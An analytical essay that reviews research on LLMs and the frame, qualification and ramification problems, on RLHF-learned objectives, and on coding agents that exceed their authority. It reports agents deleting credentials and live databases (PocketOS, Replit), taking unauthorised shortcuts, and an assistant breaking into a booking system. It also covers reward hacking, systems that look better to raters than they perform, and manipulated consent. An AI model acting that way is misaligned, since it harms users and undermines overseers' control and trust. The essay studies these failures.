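In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested models on the frame problem in the philosophers' sense. Oka prompted the model to act as a city guide and gave it ten facts, such as a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to decide which facts mattered and suggest a route. Oka then added roadworks, a closed path near a café and a train trip to a museum.

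Thirteen models each answered five times. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6 points out of 60, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41.0. Six of the nine small open-source models averaged 10 or less. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities the problem requires.

The results are weak evidence for that. There was only one prompt, and ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which came second. It didn't see the models' names, but no human graders checked its scores. The prompt contained no map, so there was no correct route. The test also made the relevance problem much easier, because someone had already reduced the city to ten facts and the model only had to sort them.

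### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a social media post showed four chatbots answering someone who wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question is a small example of the qualification problem because the car's presence at the car wash is a precondition too obvious to mention, like wearing clothes on a flight.

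A model may answer "drive" because it favours driving, even if it ignored the precondition. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares questions in which a hidden condition applies with similar questions in which it doesn't. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

They began with seven models whose internal numbers are public, which let them calculate how probable each answer was. They scored each model at distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

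score(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If the need for the car settled the question, the score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell smoothly as the distance grew, much as it did when the destination was a coffee shop:

score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop + δ

The shift δ was negative, so the need for the car counted in favour of driving. But in six of the seven models the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. These six favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings of the question, and switched to driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

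The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving, but its score followed the same pattern. It barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. Adding its average shift of −2.5 gives about −1.6, so it favoured driving to the car wash. In all seven models, the missing car worked like a drawback of walking that enough convenience could outweigh. But having the car there is a precondition for washing it, however much time walking saves.

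For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differed by a word or so. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the condition that the object is too heavy to carry. They kept only pairs on which human raters largely agreed. They then subtracted how often a model took the precaution when it wasn't needed from how often it took it when it was, and called the difference selectivity. A model that always takes the precaution scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. These are some of the results for models as they stood in July 2026:

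| | Takes the precaution when needed | Takes it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. The best models still come close to them, and the car wash question by itself makes models look less capable than they are. All ten models in the full comparison were more likely to apply a condition that wasn't there than to miss one that was.

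The exception was conditions that require an object to be present, like the car at the car wash. The models took the right action in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also told four models to list the necessary conditions before answering, which is what McCarthy's programmer tried to do by hand. This instruction didn't reliably help any of the models. GPT-5.4 missed about as many conditions as before and applied more conditions that weren't there. Two other instructions, to think step by step and to break the goal into steps, did little better. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only one produced a statistically reliable improvement, which was small. So a model that can list preconditions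 on request still has to determine which ones matter in the case at hand.

Two other experiments with the car wash question tested an instruction to describe the situation and the task before deciding. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in none of 20 attempts without the instruction and in 17 of 20 with it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same instruction, but in only 0 to 30% of attempts when the instruction was part of a long set like those in commercial products. The drop suggests that other text can easily keep a model from using a fact that it is able to use. But both experiments asked only this one question, and the right answer was always to drive, so neither could detect a model that had merely started to favour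 driving.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Impossible requests provide the clearest evidence that stating a fact differs from using it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 of them, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. Each request also includes numbers that can trap a model into calculating an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight did so in fewer than 30%.

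Models often pointed out the problem and then did what the user asked anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases and avoided the trap in only 27%. For four of the models, Wu and colleagues went back to these cases and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time, so these failures weren't due to missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat this test for cases where a model had missed the problem altogether, so ignorance may still explain some of those.

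The percentages don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy to hide the problem better. Every request was also impossible, so a model that suspected every request would have had an advantage. Telling a model to check whether the task was feasible raised its score considerably, but without feasible requests for comparison, Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had become better at recognizing impossible requests or just more suspicious of all requests.

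Similar failures happen when models act instead of giving advice. *ACCORD* (2026) examines failed runs by agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software or moving through a simulated house. In some runs, an agent using GPT-5-mini found a relevant note or document, guessed its format, and wrote a program to process it without opening it first. The agent had little reason to guess, since opening a note takes one step. Assuming that things are normal is more sensible when checking takes much more work, as it does with a potato in the tailpipe.

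### Keeping track of many changes

Tests of longer action sequences are closer to the original frame problem, because a model has to keep track of what each action changed and what it left alone. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) asks questions about eight simple worlds, with blocks to stack or trucks to load, after 1, 10 or 19 actions. When GPT-4o had to list an object's properties in its own words, it was right 88% of the time after one action, 82% after ten and 67% after 19. Its accuracy on the effects of the latest action fell much less, from 83% to 77%.

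The models also did worse over longer sequences on facts that no action could change, such as which locations are connected, even though they were given these facts at the start. McCarthy's machine, by contrast, couldn't prove that such facts still held because it lacked the necessary axioms.

Indirect effects were harder still. Handa and colleagues tested them by adding rules, for example that a block is stable if it is on the table with nothing on top of it. GPT-4o got none of the open-ended questions about these effects right, and o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, got 18.4% right. There were few questions (18.4% is about 7 out of 38), and both models date from 2024. Wu and Liu (2025) also found in *ProRAC* that some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong, so the exact scores aren't reliable.

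Wu and Liu improved many scores by having a model process one action at a time and write out the state of every object after each one. DeepSeek-V3's score on questions about effects in one of the worlds rose from 52% to 100%. The method works much like STRIPS, except that the model must copy out every unchanged fact at every step. In the remaining errors, models sometimes changed facts about objects the action hadn't touched, or updated one block and overlooked its effect on another.

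They classed these as the frame and ramification problems, which seems fair. They also connected a third kind of error with the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every precondition for an action. In these errors, though, the models failed to use the list they were given, either ignoring preconditions that the prompt stated or adding new ones.

Newer models do far better in worlds like these. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares language models with specialised planning programs on problems that spell out every action formally. It also tests them on disguised versions of the problems, with meaningless names in place of the originals, to prevent models from relying on familiar examples. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the worlds despite the disguise,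 but in another four that it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than in the original versions. Some of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. This is good evidence that a model can keep track of a changing world, because one mistake about where something is can make a later step impossible.

Results still vary widely between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the planning problems without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but solved every problem in three of the four groups with a method based on PDDL, a formal language for describing actions. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models mostly failed on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. Their most common mistake was to choose an action whose preconditions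 didn't hold. They often didn't inspect the state first, although they could have, and they rarely recognised impossible problems, although the instructions warned that there might be some. Performance seemed to depend mainly on the model, and techniques that cost 20 to 30 times as much brought no improvement on average.

Even the 200-step plans provide little evidence about the qualification problem, because in a formal planning problem someone has already listed every precondition. A formal version of the car wash question would include the condition at(car, car-wash), and the model would only have to satisfy it. Testing whether a model can sustain unstated knowledge would require a long everyday task. For instance, a robot might learn at the start that a guest is allergic to nuts and have to choose an oil for the salad 150 steps later. None of these experiments includes such a task, so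 the good results on long plans and the good results on hidden conditions don't together show that models can handle both at once.

### The lists come back

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* advises engineers to add a separate program that blocks impossible actions, because models so often ignored preconditions. *SAGE* (2026) describes such a system for household tasks. A language model proposes a plan. A checker with handwritten rules, which Fikes and Nilsson could have designed in 1971, then tests whether each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produced.

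The checker's record of the world has five fields: what the robot has reached, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open, and what is switched on. These may be enough to stop a robot from taking milk out of a closed fridge, but they won't stop it from trying to lift a cup glued to the shelf, because no field covers glue. Engineers can add fields only for obstacles they have thought of.

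Combining the checker with the language model is sensible, because the checker applies its short list every time and the model was trained on text that covers other obstacles, such as glue. But when an obstacle isn't on the list, the robot still depends on the model to use a fact that nobody has mentioned, and models do worse at this than at stating the fact when asked directly.

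## Do learned objectives fill in what designers left out?

A robot may correctly predict that its route will break the vase, but it still needs an objective that counts the breakage against that route. Engineers now often let a machine learn that objective. People choose between examples of behaviour, and an algorithm finds a reward function that fits their choices. People may object to a broken vase when they see one, even if they would never have thought to put vases on a list.

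*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) illustrates why researchers made this change with an example from Dragan's work at the self-driving car company Waymo. One question there was when a car may cross a double line. This is technically illegal in California, but sometimes it is what a passenger would want. Judging a single video of a car crossing a line is much easier than writing a rule with all its exceptions.

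### How choices become a reward

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with people called raters, who see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, r. They commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

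P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is one half. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually lower the score if the language model's behaviour moves too far from what it was before, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones that people compared. This resembles an impact penalty, except that it limits changes to the model's behaviour instead of changes to its surroundings.

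The same method could teach a robot to cross the living room. Suppose raters compare a video of the robot going round the vase in twelve seconds with one of it going through the vase in eight. With invented numbers, the reward model might learn any of the following:

| What the videos show | Raters who prefer going round | Learned advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|
| The whole room | 95 of 100 | 2.9 |
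| Only the box | 30 of 100 | −0.8 |
| Rooms without a vase | no comparison | not determined |

Raters who see the whole room teach the robot to spare the vase, although nobody wrote anything about vases. If the camera shows only the box, both trips look successful and most raters choose the faster one, so the robot learns to prefer the route that breaks the vase. If no video contains a vase, the raters' choices don't determine how the network scores breaking one, and the robot acts on whatever score the network happens to produce.

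### What the raters miss

Learning from choices improves on writing a list because people recognise many bad outcomes they wouldn't have predicted, and can take exceptions into account without stating them. A rater can approve when the robot knocks over a vase to bring medical supplies to a patient, and disapprove when it knocks one over on any other trip.

But raters can reward only what they notice. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan also describes an experiment in which researchers already knew the correct scores. After training on human feedback, the system performed worse but looked better to the raters, because its new work was harder for them to judge.

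Raters may also have false beliefs about how the world works. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in *Expectation Alignment* that if a user confuses a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state, any reward function the user would accept as correct sends the machine to the unsafe state. A rater with the same confusion would teach the machine this mistake by choosing between the switches, but not after watching what each switch did. It is therefore better to have raters compare outcomes than plans. That isn't always possible, because the outcome of a business plan or medical advice may take years to appear.

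### What nobody compared

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make it easy to see how a comparison can leave something out. Their method starts with a person who lists the objectives of a task and repeatedly asks why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic becomes saving time, which the car can measure in minutes. The reward is a weighted sum of n such measurements:

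R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

People's choices then determine the weights. If a passenger would pay $4 extra to arrive ten minutes earlier, saving a dollar is worth at most 2.5 minutes to them. If they wouldn't pay $8 for the same ten minutes, saving a dollar is worth at least 1.25 minutes. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and Shi and Knox choose questions that each rule out about half of them. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of measurements.

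If the two journeys in every pair are equally dangerous for cats, the answers can't be used to work out how much a cat matters, because the weight for cats multiplies a difference of zero. Shi and Knox can avoid this by inventing journeys that differ in whatever they want to ask about, but only if it is on the list. One of their example lists measures collisions by how sharply the car accelerates or brakes, and a car might run over a cat with very little jolt.

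Engineers don't need to list what a language model's reward model should consider, because it takes in the whole text of an answer. A rater's dislike of something nobody had thought of can therefore affect the score, but so can things that shouldn't matter. Dragan imagines raters who like an occasional emoji, and a system that then puts emojis in everything. The same could happen with persuasion if raters like it and every answer in the data uses only a little, because their choices wouldn't show that a lot of it would be bad.

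Dragan's preferred remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about the reward instead of letting it settle on a single best guess. A robot that never encountered lava in training would then treat lava as possibly terrible. This should help with situations that nobody compared, but not with the restaurant example, where the feedback is misleading and more of it would only make the machine more confident.

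### Did specifying what people want turn out to be easy?

Some researchers had expected even learned objectives to be difficult to get right. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its program could be a poor fit for what people intended. In a 2017 talk, he described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he thought was fairly realistic for fictional AI.

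In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the language model GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's mind. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, not just what they literally asked for. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and say which were which in plain words. Barnett concluded that people could soon use such a model as an explicit measure of human values. If so, the complexity of those values would show only that machines have to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

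He separated the problem of producing a function that matches human judgment from the problem of getting a machine to care about it, and argued that MIRI had called both hard. He did not claim that MIRI expected advanced machines to misunderstand people. He thought language models had made large progress on the first problem. A year later he regretted his careless wording but stood by his main point that current models don't pursue instructions to absurd literal extremes.

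Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was always making human judgments govern what the machine does, not predicting them. He later made the same point in the preface to his essay on wishes. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, useful parts that don't solve the main problem.

One objection is that engineers could connect the two by building a machine that asks a language model how good each outcome is and maximises the answer. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would maximise the ratings and might find ways to get high ratings for bad outcomes. This seems right for a powerful optimiser. A language model that misrated one plan in a thousand would be an excellent judge by human standards, but a machine that compared 100,000 plans would meet about a hundred misrated ones, and maximising the ratings would favour those rated too highly. Barnett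 is more optimistic because he expects that checking a plan will be easier than making one and that people will have other tools to help them check.

Dragan takes a position between them. In 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would not realise it should spare a house of cards. She says Google's Gemini models now have this knowledge, but she worries that nobody has a reliable way of turning a model's knowledge into the target that training optimises. Asking the model is promising, but she found that its answer could reverse with the wording. A model asked whether it would deceive people into feeling happy refused if it had to explain its answer and agreed if it had to answer only yes or no.

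Others defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. Their critics answered that training can correct both. If the training includes enough examples of good conduct, a machine that has learned "don't lie" too rigidly will lose points when it should have lied to protect someone. That is a good answer for conduct that people can see and judge, but it doesn't cover a machine that behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, since that machine would get the same score as one whose goal was to behave well.

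If Barnett is right, we should expect machines to mostly act on unstated wishes, and to get better at this as they understand people better. Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about machines much more capable than today's, so today's well-behaved assistants don't refute it. It does imply that a machine can know what people want and still not do it.

Barnett's argument is stronger for ordinary requests. The best models in Li and colleagues' tests came close to human raters at applying unstated conditions, and a model that interpreted the wish about the burning building correctly would be very unlikely to suggest an explosion. But unlike a chatbot, which only has to answer, an agent that can delete files also has to stop before it does damage.

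### A missing fact, a missing instruction or neither

An agent may do something its user didn't want because it lacked a fact or because it lacked an instruction. A robot that throws out a box with a cat inside may not have known the cat was there, or nothing in its request or training may have counted against throwing out the cat. The missing instruction more closely resembles symbolic AI's difficulty in listing everything that matters.

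An agent may also have had both and acted otherwise, either because it had a different motive or because it failed to use what it knew, like Dennett's robot R1, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon. We often can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training supplies missing instructions. The researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks that made it easy to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

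The two versions of each scenario have the same files and job, and differ only in whether they include a passage on what the agent may touch. The agent Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the passage was included, but did in 17.1% of them when it was left out. So training had filled the gap in most of these cases, but not all. Qu and colleagues designed the scenarios to separate careful agents from careless ones, so 17.1% isn't the rate in everyday use.

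The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product ran it, and the safest product was the one that stopped to ask before continuing. An agent's behavior is therefore weak evidence of the objectives its model has learned.

An impact penalty would not penalize some of this overstepping. Qu and colleagues also count it as overstepping when an agent reads private files without permission, even though this changes none of the files.

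In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying only how clearly the instruction stated the action, the target and how far a mistake would spread. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it crossed a boundary by changing the wrong thing or changing too much.

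Those figures are alarming, but only two of the 32 wordings state both the action and the target completely. Many failures also came from ordinary ambiguity, such as "the old one" when several things were old, and a person would have needed to ask too. Agents that deleted more than necessary are closer to the example of the robot and the vase. Ji and colleagues also found that warning agents that the action would affect a shared live system hardly made them less likely to act, so the agents apparently gave little weight to a relevant fact they had.

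Clearer requests reduce unauthorised side effects but don't eliminate them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found such effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% when the request was clear and the difficulty lay in how the task was set up. Side effects were more common when one record depended on another or the task involved several tools. To illustrate, an agent that cancels a meeting might also release the room that a second meeting needs. This is the ramification problem again, and here the agent may well have lacked a fact, such as that the second meeting used the same room.

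### When the agent could have complied

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent can finish within its authority but that also offer a tempting unauthorised shortcut. More capable models took the shortcut more often, and the most capable overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. If ignorance were the main cause, one would expect more capable models to overstep less often.

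This is evidence against the hope that better understanding brings better conduct. It isn't decisive, because a weak model may give up before it reaches the shortcut, and Cao and colleagues selected shortcuts that would tempt real agents. They also point out that, for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. But they had 25,207 runs, or about 39 per task, and one clean success among that many shows that the task can be done without overstepping, not that the agents that failed could easily have done better.

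More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software environments. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks, and extra reasoning had no consistent effect. Letting the agent ask the person it worked for could help. This suggests some agents lacked an instruction that a short answer could supply, although pausing to ask might also remind an agent of a limit it already had.

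Agents overstepped their permissions more under ordinary task pressures than in response to planted malicious instructions, so protecting against attackers would miss much of the problem. They also overstepped about as often when no direct harm followed as when it did, so training an agent to avoid harm may not teach it to stay within its permissions.

Asking the user has limits too. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, but someone who has just approved thirty in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

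In 2026 an agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with backups, and disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the company. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was reportedly doing a job in a test environment, and nothing in its instructions enforced that limit. This looks like a missing instruction, though the agent may also have been mistaken about which system it was changing. A careful engineer would probably have taken the limit for granted.

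In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted more than 1,200 records from a live database. The user complained publicly that it had ignored his order to freeze all changes. If his account is right, the agent already had the relevant instruction, so a longer list of prohibitions might not have saved the data. It is unclear whether the agent lost track of the order or gave it too little weight. In either case, the simplest protection is to deny the agent permission to delete live data, which works whatever its objective is.

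### Objectives that go out of date

Even if designers captured everything their users cared about by the end of training, they would still face what *The Specification Trap* calls the "extended frame problem", in which a system creates situations its fixed values don't fit. Austin Spizzirri, who wrote the paper, distinguishes this from the familiar worry that the world after training may differ from the training data. He thinks the meanings of the concepts change too, so new data in the old vocabulary won't repair the objective.

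One of his examples is a system that learns to value transparency, which its designers understand as giving clear explanations. It becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. These still count as transparent under the old objective. In another example, an assistant learns to get users' consent before it does anything important. Users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused, partly because trusting users are easier to assist. The assistant still has their explicit approval, but it has influenced the judgment behind that approval.

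Both examples describe plausible failures, but neither needs a new concept. People knew the difference between a convincing explanation and an honest one long before computers, and courts have long set aside agreements obtained by abusing someone's trust. The designers chose a measure that was too narrow for a concept people already had, so the examples are closer to the forgotten vase than Spizzirri suggests. Because people already had the wider concept, a language model may have learned it from its training text, even if the reward doesn't use it.

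He also describes reward hacking as an instance of the extended frame problem, because a system in training finds answers unlike any that the reward model has scored before. But this can happen in an afternoon, without any change in the world or in anyone's concepts, so it is better to describe those answers as ones that nobody compared.

People can update a learned objective. Engineers can collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model, and raters can mark down an explanation once they know it is false. Spizzirri accepts that updating is the right direction but thinks current methods only replace one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. Between updates, the system still optimises a fixed objective. He locates the trap in closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the activity it governs.

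He distinguishes between closure of the model's weights, its objective, human oversight and the concepts it uses to interpret values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its weights are updated every hour. An open system would revise its concept of consent through continuing contact with people and with the results of its actions.

This undervalues frequent updates. Suppose the gap between an objective and what people want grows steadily after each update. Updating every month instead of every six months then cuts the average gap to a sixth, whatever the logical status of the objective. Spizzirri partly concedes this when he says that current methods work as long as updates come often enough to keep the gap tolerable. He worries about systems that can exploit the gap faster than people can close it, which is reasonable, especially when a later update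 can't undo the damage, such as a deleted database.

Spizzirri's own example of consent also counts against the remedy. If a system keeps adjusting its values in response to users it has taught to approve of whatever it does, their approval will wrongly suggest that all is well. A fixed rule against cultivating trust in order to win approval might protect users better. Spizzirri recognises that people or incentives could corrupt an open system, and that whatever monitors it might itself become fixed. He thinks these risks are manageable because people can observe a system's development as they observe a child's. But adults have long experience of raising children, and a child, unlike an AI system, can't copy itself or talk to a million people at once.

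Spizzirri exempts tools that do limited jobs under supervision, for which he thinks a fixed specification is often adequate. Coding agents started out as such tools. Once users let them run commands on live systems without approving each one, they no longer clearly qualify for the exemption, even if the objective they learned in training has not changed.
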